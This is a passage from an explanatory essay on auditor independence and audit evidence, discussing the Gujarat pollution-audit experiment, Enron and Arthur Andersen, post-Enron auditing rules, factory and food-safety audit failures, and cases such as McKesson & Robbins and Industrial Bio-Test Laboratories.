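Many audit firms worked in both the reformed and control groups at once, so Duflo and colleagues could check whether the results arose because more honest auditors had volunteered for the reformed group. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at a control plant, so its reporting evidently changed with its incentives. A similar comparison that also used the backchecks found a difference in the same direction, but it had fewer readings and the difference was not statistically significant.

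### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the control group. J-PAL, the research centre with which the four economists are affiliated, gives the reduction as 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty control plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

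The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants cleaned up the most, though not enough to comply, probably because the board punished large violations much more severely than small ones. This left plants slightly over the limit with little to fear from an honest auditor. When the board's inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

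The same team also tested increasing government inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 per plant each year. In preliminary results from the companion report by Duflo and colleagues, the board cited more plants for violations, but without an increase in costly penalties, pollution did not fall significantly.

The reform also did not increase the share of plants that submitted an audit. In both groups, roughly three in ten plants submitted none in a given year. Especially dirty control plants appear to have been among them, so a regulator who looked only at the submitted reports would have missed some of the worst polluters.

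### Which parts of the reform mattered

The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the experiment shows only that the whole package worked. Reported pollution was higher at reformed plants from the first season, before any bonus existed, so the bonus can't be the only cause. But random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and backchecks all began together.

Reported pollution at reformed plants had been falling, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that some under-reporting remained after the first-year reforms and that the bonus reduced it. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and they had just shown auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings. Part of the jump may therefore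 have come from auditors realising how closely they were being checked.

The evidence that backchecks alone make auditors more accurate is weaker. Auditors of control plants, whom the plants still chose and paid, reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a backcheck. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

No comparable evidence separates the effect of who chooses the auditor from the effect of who pays. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on each other. Central payment, like a levy, does little if plants still choose their auditors. If a regulator assigns auditors but nobody checks their work, a plant can pay its auditor on the side for a clean report. If the work is backchecked but plants still choose their auditors, auditors have a reason to be known for leniency. South Korea changed only who chose the auditor, and the improvement seems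 to have been small, which fits this argument. But the two settings differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

### Costs and complex audits

Proper audits cost about $400 more per plant each year than the old ones, and backchecks added $180, according to the companion report. Duflo and colleagues value the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, using the charges that China and Colombia levy on polluters. More than 60% of that value comes from airborne particulates, although the overall fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. The researchers also could not precisely measure what plants spent on reducing pollution, and they could not rule out a net benefit of zero. The evidence that the reform made reports more accurate is much stronger than the evidence that its benefits exceeded its costs.

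The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than ones the plants choose and pay, and called the old system "a very bad, even disingenuous, baseline". The objection underrates the trial, which also measured the scale of the false reporting and the response of the plants, neither of which was obvious beforehand. But the poor baseline does limit how far the results apply, because central assignment has much less to correct where auditors already report most violations. The researchers expected a smaller benefit at Gujarat's largest polluters, whose auditors are mostly non-profit colleges with less need to please a client.

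The design also depended on a cheap way to check auditors' readings. A college could sample the same pipe again a few days later and compare the two numbers. But a financial audit or a review of a firm's safety management involves judgements on which competent auditors can honestly disagree. Paying a bonus for matching a second opinion in these audits would reward auditors for guessing what the checker will think, whether or not the checker is right.

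Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning a financial auditor to the same client for longer than a year, because learning a client's books takes time. A regulator cannot save money by making backchecks very rare and the penalties very large, because auditors would then have more reason to bribe the checkers and fewer checkers to bribe. The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, which may have been too short for auditors and checkers to start colluding.

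### What Gujarat did afterwards

The board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued new guidelines on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee for each audit. 3ie also lists rechecks by academic auditors among the changes, but it does not list the accuracy bonus.

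In 2022 India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits government bodies, examined 26 of the audit reports, from 2017 to 2019, and concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated". CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter in its review of air pollution control in Gujarat, describes auditors' readings that did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 reports estimated the total quantity of pollutants emitted, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board did not raise the omissions with the auditors or publish the reports.

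Random assignment clearly did not guarantee useful audits once the researchers had left. But CAG's findings do not contradict the experiment. Many of the 26 were large installations such as power stations and refineries, unlike the textile plants in the trial, and CAG did not say whether the mismatched readings were too low. The board also had less capacity to follow up reports, because the state had abolished 223 of its 728 posts in 2018.

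Other Indian regulators have copied parts of the design. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) exempted plants in its "Orange" pollution category from routine inspections if they submitted a yearly audit by an auditor the board had picked at random. National rules from August 2025 also provide for random assignment, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that firms can also hire auditors to check their own compliance. The rules bar auditors from having financial ties to the firms they audit, but do not address the conflict of interest that arises when the firm pays for the audit. They leave fees to any guidelines the central government may issue.

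## Consulting work, long relationships, job moves and shareholdings

An auditor can have ties to a client beyond the audit fee. The audit firm may sell the client consulting work, and the same staff may audit it year after year. Members of the audit team may own the client's shares or hope to work for it. American and European law regulates all of these ties in financial auditing. Whether the rules work depends partly on whether the ties lead auditors to knowingly sign false reports or to misjudge the evidence in good faith.

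### Collusion and unconscious bias

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most auditors who favour a client believe what they sign, and that deliberate corruption is the exception. These auditors read ambiguous evidence in the client's favour and examine unwelcome evidence more critically. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, had already told business readers that even an honest and meticulous auditor can distort the accounts without meaning to, because bookkeeping is often subjective and audit firms are close to their clients. Economists such as DeAngelo usually assume instead that an auditor who stays silent about a violation has chosen to do so.

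Moore and colleagues describe how such a bias might grow into fraud. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor lets it pass to justify the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear breach and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are both covering it up. They offer this as a hypothesis about cases like Enron and did not test it.

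If they are right, penalties will do less than economists expect. A fine can deter an auditor who knows that a report is false, but an auditor who believes the report sees little reason to fear one. Bazerman and Loewenstein, in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, therefore urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to eliminate the conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training and stronger sanctions.

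The evidence from working auditors is an experiment with 139 of them, which the 2002 article used as proof, according to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes how the auditors, all from one of the four largest accounting firms, judged five accounting problems for which the rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second 21%.

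The clients were imaginary and nobody had to defend an answer, so a real client might have more influence. But the result is not especially strong, because the two groups' answers did not differ significantly when the auditors worked out the right figures themselves. All the participants had also recently left Arthur Andersen, Enron's disgraced auditor, and had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, which probably made them more suspicious than usual.

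The experiment also could not show whether the auditors believed their answers. Moore and colleagues tested that in the laboratory with 112 people, mostly young adults and none recruited as auditors. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each with an adviser. The advisers then valued the company privately and earned a bonus if they came close to a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million. Sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. They had a reason to be accurate and nothing to gain from favouring the client, so they probably believed their figures. They also underestimated their bias. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below the panel.

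How advisers were paid made no significant difference to these private valuations. Advisers were biased whether they earned a flat fee, shared in the client's gains or hoped for future business. In another experiment, with 112 people, it also made no significant difference whether advisers had got to know their clients, only sat beside them or never met them.

This suggests that working for someone can bias a judgement even without a financial reward. If so, banning consulting would remove only part of the problem. But the payments were a few dollars, perhaps too little to matter, and an adviser who helps a client negotiate is more openly partisan than an auditor. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed. An auditor who writes down a pollution reading without taking a sample almost certainly knows it, so unconscious bias explains little of what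 happened there. Unconscious bias is more plausible where the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in accounting.

The accounting scholar Nelson responded that people should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered that doing nothing was the greater risk.

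### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it collapsed in late 2001. It needed a good credit rating to run its trading business, so it moved assets and debts to affiliated entities that it left out of its financial statements. In October 2000, these affiliates held about $27 billion of the $60 billion in assets that Enron considered its own, according to the U.S. Senate's report on the role of Enron's board. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of the partnerships that did business with the company.

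Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit, and the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that it earned another $27 million from consulting. Under the assumptions of the earlier example of a false clean report, with a 5% chance of exposure and counting only the audit fee, honesty would have been more profitable only if exposure cost Andersen more than about $610 million. Including the consulting fees raises that threshold to about $1.3 billion.

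Andersen was also checking its own advice. It had received $5.7 million in fees connected with the partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The Senate report adds that Andersen had advocated the accounting method for a group of transactions called the Raptors, then decided it violated accounting rules. Correcting the accounting cut Enron's shareholder equity by $1.2 billion in October 2001.

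Carl Bass belonged to Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions. He began to object to Enron's accounting in 1999, and Andersen reassigned him after Enron executives complained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. He questioned, among other deals, one with the video chain Blockbuster on which Enron wanted to show a $50 million gain. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes an Andersen executive's handwritten note, "Client sees need to replace Carl". Moore and colleagues write that Andersen's top management overruled the standards group's recommendations on Enron.

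In February 2001 an internal Andersen e-mail suggested concerns at the firm about how Enron disclosed the partnerships. A week later an Andersen partner told Enron's audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosures and would sign off on them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. Andersen had therefore discovered at least some of the problems and failed to report them. The partners who overruled Bass must have known about the objections, though they may have persuaded themselves that he was wrong.

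Enron's board set up an inquiry after the scandal broke. In the resulting *Report of Investigation*, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) concluded that the transactions had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion in about a year, and that Andersen had failed in its professional responsibilities. An Andersen managing partner called the report an attempt to shift blame from Enron's leadership and board. The board had an interest in blaming its auditor, but Bass's e-mails came from Andersen's own files.

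Andersen destroyed many of its other Enron documents. On 9 October 2001 one of its lawyers, Nancy Temple, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable", according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen for Destroying Documents*. She and a colleague repeatedly reminded staff to follow the firm's retention policy, which required them to destroy papers not needed for the permanent audit file. A partner told 89 employees that if they destroyed documents under the normal policy and someone sued the next day, "that's great", according to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal.

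Andersen learned of the SEC's inquiry on 19 October. Four days later David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, called an urgent meeting to organise an "expedited effort" to dispose of documents, according to an Andersen statement reported by CFO. The SEC served a subpoena on 8 November. The next day Duncan's secretary wrote "No more shredding" in an e-mail, according to Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory*. Andersen later voluntarily disclosed the destruction to the authorities, and the U.S. House of Representatives (2002) gave it credit for this at a hearing.

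On 14 March 2002 prosecutors made public an indictment of Andersen for obstruction of justice. Large clients, including Merck, FedEx and Delta Air Lines, dropped the firm that month. On 15 June a jury convicted Andersen, which then stopped auditing public companies. According to Perkins Coie's *Document Retention and Destruction Post-Arthur Andersen*, jurors said afterwards that they had based their decision on a single e-mail and not on the shredding. In the e-mail, an Andersen lawyer suggested changes to a memo about an Enron press release. By 2005 Andersen had shrunk from 28,000 employees to about 200, according to LawFuel's *Did Arthur Andersen take a bad rap for tossing documents*.

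The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's obstruction conviction on 31 May 2005 in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong or had a particular official proceeding in mind, as Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* explains. The decision concerned the obstruction charge and did not clear Andersen's audits. It also came too late to revive the firm, as Hasnas points out in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*.

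Andersen's clients left in large numbers only when Enron had collapsed and the firm faced a criminal prosecution, though people often cite it as proof that clients abandon a disgraced auditor. Andersen had survived an earlier scandal at Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. Moore and colleagues report that regulators found Andersen had conspired to hide accurate figures in that case too. An auditor tempted to cover for a client therefore could not have been sure of such a severe penalty.

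The case is also poor evidence against consulting in particular, because Enron chose and paid Andersen, bought consulting from it and exchanged staff with it at the same time. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times in January 2002 that there was not yet enough information to tell whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgement.

### The rules after Enron

Congress responded to the scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The European Union adopted stricter rules for listed companies, banks and insurers in 2014. In the table, the American ban on shareholdings comes from SEC rules, and the other American measures come from the Act.

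| Tie | United States | European Union (2014 reform) |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | An auditor may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, financial systems, valuations, internal audit and some other services | A longer list of banned services, and a cap on fees for the rest at 70% of the average audit fee over three years |
| Long relationships | The lead partner must rotate after five years, but the firm can stay | Key partners must rotate after seven years and the firm after ten, with extensions to 20 or 24 years in some cases |
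| Job moves | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on its audit within the past year | A key audit partner must wait two years before taking a senior post at the client |
| Shareholdings | The audit firm, the audit team and their close family may not own the client's shares | The audit firm and staff directly involved may not own them, except through diversified funds |

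### Consulting

By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, according to Moore and colleagues. In 2000 the SEC proposed banning several of these services for audit clients. The firms lobbied hard, and Congress pressed the SEC to accept a weaker rule that only required companies to disclose what they paid their auditor for each kind of work. Enron collapsed the following year. Moore and colleagues consider a ban adopted later incomplete because it leaves out tax services and lets the audit regulator grant exemptions.

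Defenders of consulting argue that an auditor who advises a client understands its business better and so may be more likely to discover an error. The disclosure rule gave researchers the data to test whether consulting also makes the auditor less likely to report one. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought relatively more nonaudit services from their auditor were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, the measure researchers used in South Korea.

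Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, reexamined the question and found that the result for accruals depended on how researchers measured them. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts. Corrections were no more common where the auditor had sold financial systems or internal audit services, both of which the Act banned. They were less common where the auditor had sold tax services, and more common where it had charged fees for unspecified other services.

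These studies do not support the claim that consulting fees generally corrupt audits. They cannot rule out harm either, because companies choose how much consulting to buy and a successful cover-up never leads to a correction. The case for a ban is stronger if the aim is for auditors to appear independent. Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which people who knew about a consulting relationship saw the auditor as less independent.

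### Job moves and shareholdings

Auditors at all levels often take jobs with clients, according to Moore and colleagues. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the client before leaving. After the move, the former auditor knows how the audit firm tests the accounts, and former colleagues may hesitate to challenge a friend. A cooling-off period, a required wait before an auditor can join a client, delays the job and gives the audit team's membership time to change. The American rule lasts only a year and covers only the most senior posts, so it does little about a junior auditor who hopes to join the client's finance department.

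*Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director had larger unexplained accruals than other companies and were more likely to just meet analysts' forecasts. This is consistent with weaker audits, but companies that hire former auditors may differ in other ways. The comparison also does not show how long a cooling-off period needs to be.

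The argument for banning shareholdings is simpler. An auditor who owns shares in a client loses money if an honest report lowers their price. Audit reports also serve people deciding whether to buy, and an auditor who already owns shares gains when a new investor pays too much for them. Auditors therefore can't rely on the defence investment analysts sometimes give for owning the shares they recommend, which is that it ties their own money to their advice. Researchers can say little about how much harm such holdings would do, because the ban leaves few auditors with shares to study. But the ban is easy to justify, because an audit firm gives up no useful knowledge by not owning shares in its client.

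### Rotation

Moore and colleagues favour replacing the audit firm on a fixed schedule, because a new firm has no earlier decisions to defend. Replacing only the partner is a weaker safeguard. A new partner may be less attached to the client's managers, but would still have to admit a colleague's mistake to correct it, and the firm could still lose the account. Moore and colleagues cite several studies that found auditors became less independent and made worse decisions the longer they worked with a client.

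*Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) compared companies that regulators had cited for fraud with similar companies. It found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's tenure, and found no evidence that it was more likely after a long one. A new auditor may miss errors because it does not yet know the client's business, so frequent rotation could make auditors more willing to report problems but less able to find them.

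But most of these companies had chosen to change auditors, and companies in trouble have more reason to do so. This may explain part of the extra fraud. The finding is a reason to avoid very short terms, but it does not show that replacing an auditor after ten years would increase fraud.

### Repeat visits and team make-up in factory audits

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studies what happens when the same individual auditor returns to a factory. It analyses 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. Most of the factories supplied foreign brands with goods such as clothes, electronics and toys. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 per audit.

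Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. They also controlled for the number of times the company had already audited the factory, since factories may fix the problems that earlier audits expose.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
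| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | 2% more |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No significant difference |

Teams with a more experienced member also recorded more violations, though each additional year of experience added fewer. Nobody repeated the audits, so a higher count could partly reflect auditors who cite trivial faults. The company did not assign auditors at random, but it mainly considered language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so there is little reason to suspect that it sent lenient auditors back to particular factories.

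Returning auditors report slightly fewer violations, about one fewer in every three or four audits. They may concentrate on the problems they found last time and miss new ones, or they may grow friendly with managers and leave out some of what they find. The data don't show which explanation is right. Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual auditors, which an auditing company can do without giving up the client. The drawback is that rotation can make audits slower, since managers of auditing companies told them that an auditor who knows the factory can finish sooner.

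Auditors told Short and colleagues that the factories tend to have female workers and male managers, and that the workers speak more openly to women. This may partly explain why female auditors record more violations. Male managers may be more open with men, which could give mixed teams an advantage, but their results were not significantly better than those of all-female teams.

The training result is a reason to doubt Bazerman and Loewenstein's advice to forget about training auditors. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses recorded about one more violation per audit. The courses may do nothing about bias, but they taught practical skills that even an unbiased auditor needs, such as how to detect a manipulated payroll. None of the managers Short and colleagues interviewed said they considered gender when choosing a team, and very few clients tried to influence who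 was on it.

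## Access to evidence and repeat checks

A well-trained auditor with no ties to the auditee can still sign a false clean report if the evidence is forged or incomplete. Whether an auditor finds a violation depends largely on procedure. The auditor usually agrees the scope of the work, chooses samples, looks for evidence the auditee does not control, interviews staff and records the results. A second person then reviews the file. A dishonest auditee can defeat any of these steps, and even an honest one can weaken several by asking for a quick and cheap visit.

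### Scope

An audit's scope sets out which sites, activities and rules the auditor will examine. If it leaves out the source of a danger, an accurate report can still mislead. In 2007 the American Institute of Baking, a large food auditor, gave an "excellent" rating to the plant that made Veggie Booty, a children's snack. The audit did not cover the plant's suppliers, one of which had sold it spices tainted with salmonella. As many as 2,000 people fell ill, according to The New York Times' *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors*.

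Which standard an auditor applies matters as much as which site it inspects. An auditor rated Jensen Farms in Colorado "superior" a few weeks before investigators linked its cantaloupes to a deadly listeria outbreak. The auditor had compared the farm only with basic industry standards, not with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012). The rating may have been accurate within its scope, but nobody had checked whether the cantaloupes were safe to eat, which a shopper or retailer might have taken "superior" to mean.

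An audit of the Peanut Corporation of America shows how little an auditor can learn within a narrow scope. In March 2008 AIB sent Eugene Hatfield, an expert in fresh produce, to the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia. The company knew when he was coming, paid for the audit and allowed him one day. When he asked for more time, the company agreed to pay for it only in future audits. Hatfield did not know that peanuts were prone to salmonella, and AIB did not require him to test for it. He checked that the plant had a system for testing its products, but apparently never asked for the results. The company's own tests had found salmonella as early as June 2007.

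Hatfield rated the plant "superior". Salmonella from its products sickened an estimated 22,500 people, and nine are believed to have died.

The audit requirements may have been broader than the audit Hatfield carried out. Kellogg, which bought the plant's peanut paste, said they included a review of test results, according to the trade blog Perishable Pundit. Kellogg had also received written results showing no salmonella, but they came from the Peanut Corporation itself. Asking whether a plant tests its products only establishes that a procedure exists, so an auditor who wants to know whether the products are safe has to see all the results or take samples for an outside laboratory. That costs more, and many food companies chose the cheapest audits, at about $1,000, when the FDA was spending $8,000 to inspect a plant.

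### Samples

An auditor can rarely examine every record, so it examines a sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the records contain a fault, and that the auditor recognises a share *s* of the faulty records it sees. A random sample of *n* records then exposes at least one fault with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

| Records with a fault | Faulty records the auditor recognises | Chance that a sample of 59 exposes one |
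|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 95% |
| 1% | All | 45% |
| 5% | One in ten | 26% |
| 5% | None | 0% |

A larger sample helps in the second and third rows but not in the last, where the forgeries fool the auditor every time. The formula also assumes that the auditor draws records at random from a complete list. If managers pick the records or keep a second set of books, even a large sample contains only what they want the auditor to see.

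### Evidence the auditee does not control

McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, reported assets of more than $87 million for 1937. About $19 million of them did not exist, including $10 million of inventory and $9 million that customers supposedly owed. The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a convicted fraudster. He and three of his brothers had faked a trade in raw drug ingredients, according to the SEC's summary of its 1940 findings, reprinted in *Accounting Series Releases* (1968).

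On paper, five Canadian suppliers sold goods to McKesson and kept them in their own warehouses. An agent resold the goods to foreign customers, and a Montreal banking firm handled the money. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were either fictitious or fronts for Coster. Price Waterhouse, which audited Coster's companies for 14 years, saw invoices, shipping notices and bank statements that agreed with one another because the conspirators had produced them all.

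The auditors did look for outside evidence, and received letters, mailed directly to their offices, in which the five suppliers confirmed how much stock they held. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) told its members that these letters appeared to be forgeries. A confirmation is weak evidence unless the auditor has separately established that the sender exists and is independent of the client. The same problem arose decades later with the missing cash at Wirecard, a German payments company.

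Writing to the customers would probably have worked better, because they were real foreign firms that had never done this business with McKesson. The auditors discussed doing so, but Coster asked them not to. They agreed, partly because the agent had guaranteed the debts up to $900,000, though that was only about a tenth of the fictitious amount. The accounts also looked excellent, with no bad debts. When the fraud came out, a Price Waterhouse man exclaimed, "Why, that's the best-run department in the business", according to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*.

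Price Waterhouse spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, about 97% of them on parts of the company where there was no fraud. It spent the remaining hours, roughly 630, on the two units Coster ran directly, which held about 30% of the reported assets.

The firm argued that no practical audit could be expected to expose a conspiracy led by the president, and that such frauds were too rare to justify the cost of trying. The SEC agreed that the firm had largely followed accepted practice. It also doubted that checking every transaction would have helped, since the same staff would only have read more forgeries. But it concluded that alert auditors should have noticed the fraud, and that inspecting stock and confirming debts would have exposed it.

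The SEC's argument is stronger. Until 1935 the invented goods were supposedly in McKesson's own plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut, so the auditors could have checked for them by walking through a storeroom. By the time the SEC reported, the profession had made both steps normal practice. Its *Statements on Auditing Procedure* explained that an auditor could attend the client's stocktaking, watch how the staff counted and ask for test counts.

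### Private interviews

Workers know whether managers lock the fire exits on ordinary days, which an inventory count cannot show. On 20 August 2012, the Italian certification company RINA certified that Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, met SA8000. Social Accountability International, a non-profit in New York, owns this standard for working conditions. RINA had not visited the factory. The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012) reports that a Pakistani subcontractor had inspected it between 25 June and 5 July.

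On 11 September a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. The factory had no fire alarms, the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked and grids covered the windows, according to the official findings cited in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. The cause of the fire is still in dispute. Pakistan's Supreme Court has acquitted two men sentenced to death over it, Abbasi reports in *Pakistan Supreme Court acquits MQM men sentenced to death*. Whatever the cause, a safety audit should have covered the exits.

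Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, visited in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 for a European clothing company that was considering the factory as a supplier, and found a locked fire exit each time. On the last visit, managers showed him forms that employees had supposedly signed to confirm they had received evacuation training. The employees told him they had not received the training or signed the forms, which an auditor who relied on documents alone would not have discovered.

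Interviews fail when workers are afraid to answer honestly. The Clean Clothes Campaign reports that survivors of the Karachi fire said managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors about working conditions. *The Karachi Fire* (2012), by Partners for Dignity & Rights, quotes a statement in which Social Accountability International conceded after the fire that such pressure was common in some areas. The New York Times found another example at the Rosita factory, where auditors recorded no complaints from workers. Ten months later the workers rioted, and some said that guards had beaten or sexually harassed them.

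The auditor has to choose which workers to interview and speak to them where no supervisor can watch. Interviewing many workers also makes it harder for managers to work out who complained. Even then, a worker who needs the job may say nothing, so silence is much weaker evidence than a complaint.

RINA (2018) maintains that the factory complied with the standard during the audit and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire. Shaikh found a locked exit that same July, which makes RINA's account hard to believe. RINA has not released the audit report, which might settle the matter. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286* reports that Social Accountability International's own inquiry found that the auditors had missed falsified documents and that the factory had denied them access to some areas.

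### Announced and unannounced visits

Managers who know the date of an audit can hide some faults temporarily. One Ali Enterprises worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on audit days. A supervisor told The New York Times that managers also put up first-aid boxes before a visit and put them away afterwards. But they could not have removed the factory's illegal wooden mezzanine for a day. Unannounced audits are most useful for finding faults that managers can quickly fix and then let return.

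Unannounced audits are less useful for detecting misconduct that stops when an auditor walks in. The Westland/Hallmark meat company in California passed 17 audits in 2007, the same year an undercover video showed its workers using forklifts to force sick cows into the slaughterhouse. Workers would be unlikely to do this in front of an auditor, so exposing it takes covert observation or a witness.

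These cases suggest that notice makes audits less reliable, but they don't measure by how much. The Peanut Corporation's auditor also had too little time and knew too little about peanuts, so he might have missed the salmonella on a surprise visit too. The Gujarat experiment doesn't measure the effect of notice either, because it did not vary how much warning plants received. A direct test would assign announced and unannounced visits to similar factories at random.

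When an audit is unannounced, the manager who understands the records may be away, and the auditor may waste a day waiting for someone to find the files. Auditors can avoid much of this by scheduling the document review and arriving without notice only for the physical inspection and interviews.

### Records and review

An auditor's working records let someone else check what the auditor did and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In the 1970s, US regulators learned how much they had relied on laboratory reports without such a check. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), then the country's largest private laboratory, tested the safety of chemicals and drugs for the companies that sold them. It conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all such tests, according to *Ashamed to Put My Name to It* (2023).

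Mistakes and inconsistencies in IBT's safety data led an FDA expert to visit the laboratory. The expert found animals in unhealthy conditions, incomplete data and entirely fabricated records, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. Employees of both IBT and its client Monsanto were convicted in the case. The outside checker, IBT, was itself dishonest, so asking for more independent testing would not have helped unless someone also inspected the testers.

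FDA inspections in the 1970s showed that some safety studies had not followed acceptable practice, and the agency responded with the good laboratory practice rules, which took effect in June 1979, according to RQA. The section headings in the University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* show that the rules cover each study's plan, the conduct of the work, and the storage and retention of records, and that they let the FDA disqualify a laboratory. A written plan makes it harder to change a study's method unnoticed after seeing the results. With the original records, an inspector can trace a figure in the final report back to the day someone measured it.

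ENSSER, a European scientists' group critical of industry testing, correctly objects that good laboratory practice does not guarantee a study's scientific quality. A laboratory can keep perfect records of a badly designed experiment, and it can also falsify its records. Able Laboratories passed several FDA inspections before investigators uncovered large-scale data falsification in 2005, according to LCGC International (2025). The fraud centred on the software that stored its chemical test results. Inspectors now want the electronic records and the log of changes to them, because a paper printout can show a passing result and omit the earlier failed ones.

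Review by a colleague has a similar weakness, because the reviewer can notice missing work or poor reasoning in the file but is unlikely to notice that the underlying evidence is false. The SEC found that the partner in charge of the McKesson audit did not know the industry's business practices well enough to make a searching review. RINA approved a factory that it knew only from its subcontractor's work.

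### Repeat checks

A backcheck avoids this weakness because the second auditor returns to the site and gathers new evidence. Nobody organised one for the Peanut Corporation, but several auditors visited its plants for different clients. The table combines The New York Times' account with reports from Medical Xpress (2009) and CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009).

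| Auditor | Plant | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nestlé's own staff | Blakely, 2002 | Nestlé, a potential buyer | No plan for hazards such as salmonella; rodent droppings and insects |
| Nestlé's own staff | Plainview, Texas, 2006 | Nestlé | Similar problems; Nestlé rejected the supplier |
| AIB | Blakely, 2008 | Peanut Corporation | "Superior" |
| AIB | Plainview, 2008 | Peanut Corporation | "Superior" |
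| NSF Cook & Thurber | Blakely | American International Group, an insurer | 91 out of 100, with nearly two dozen "minor" problems |

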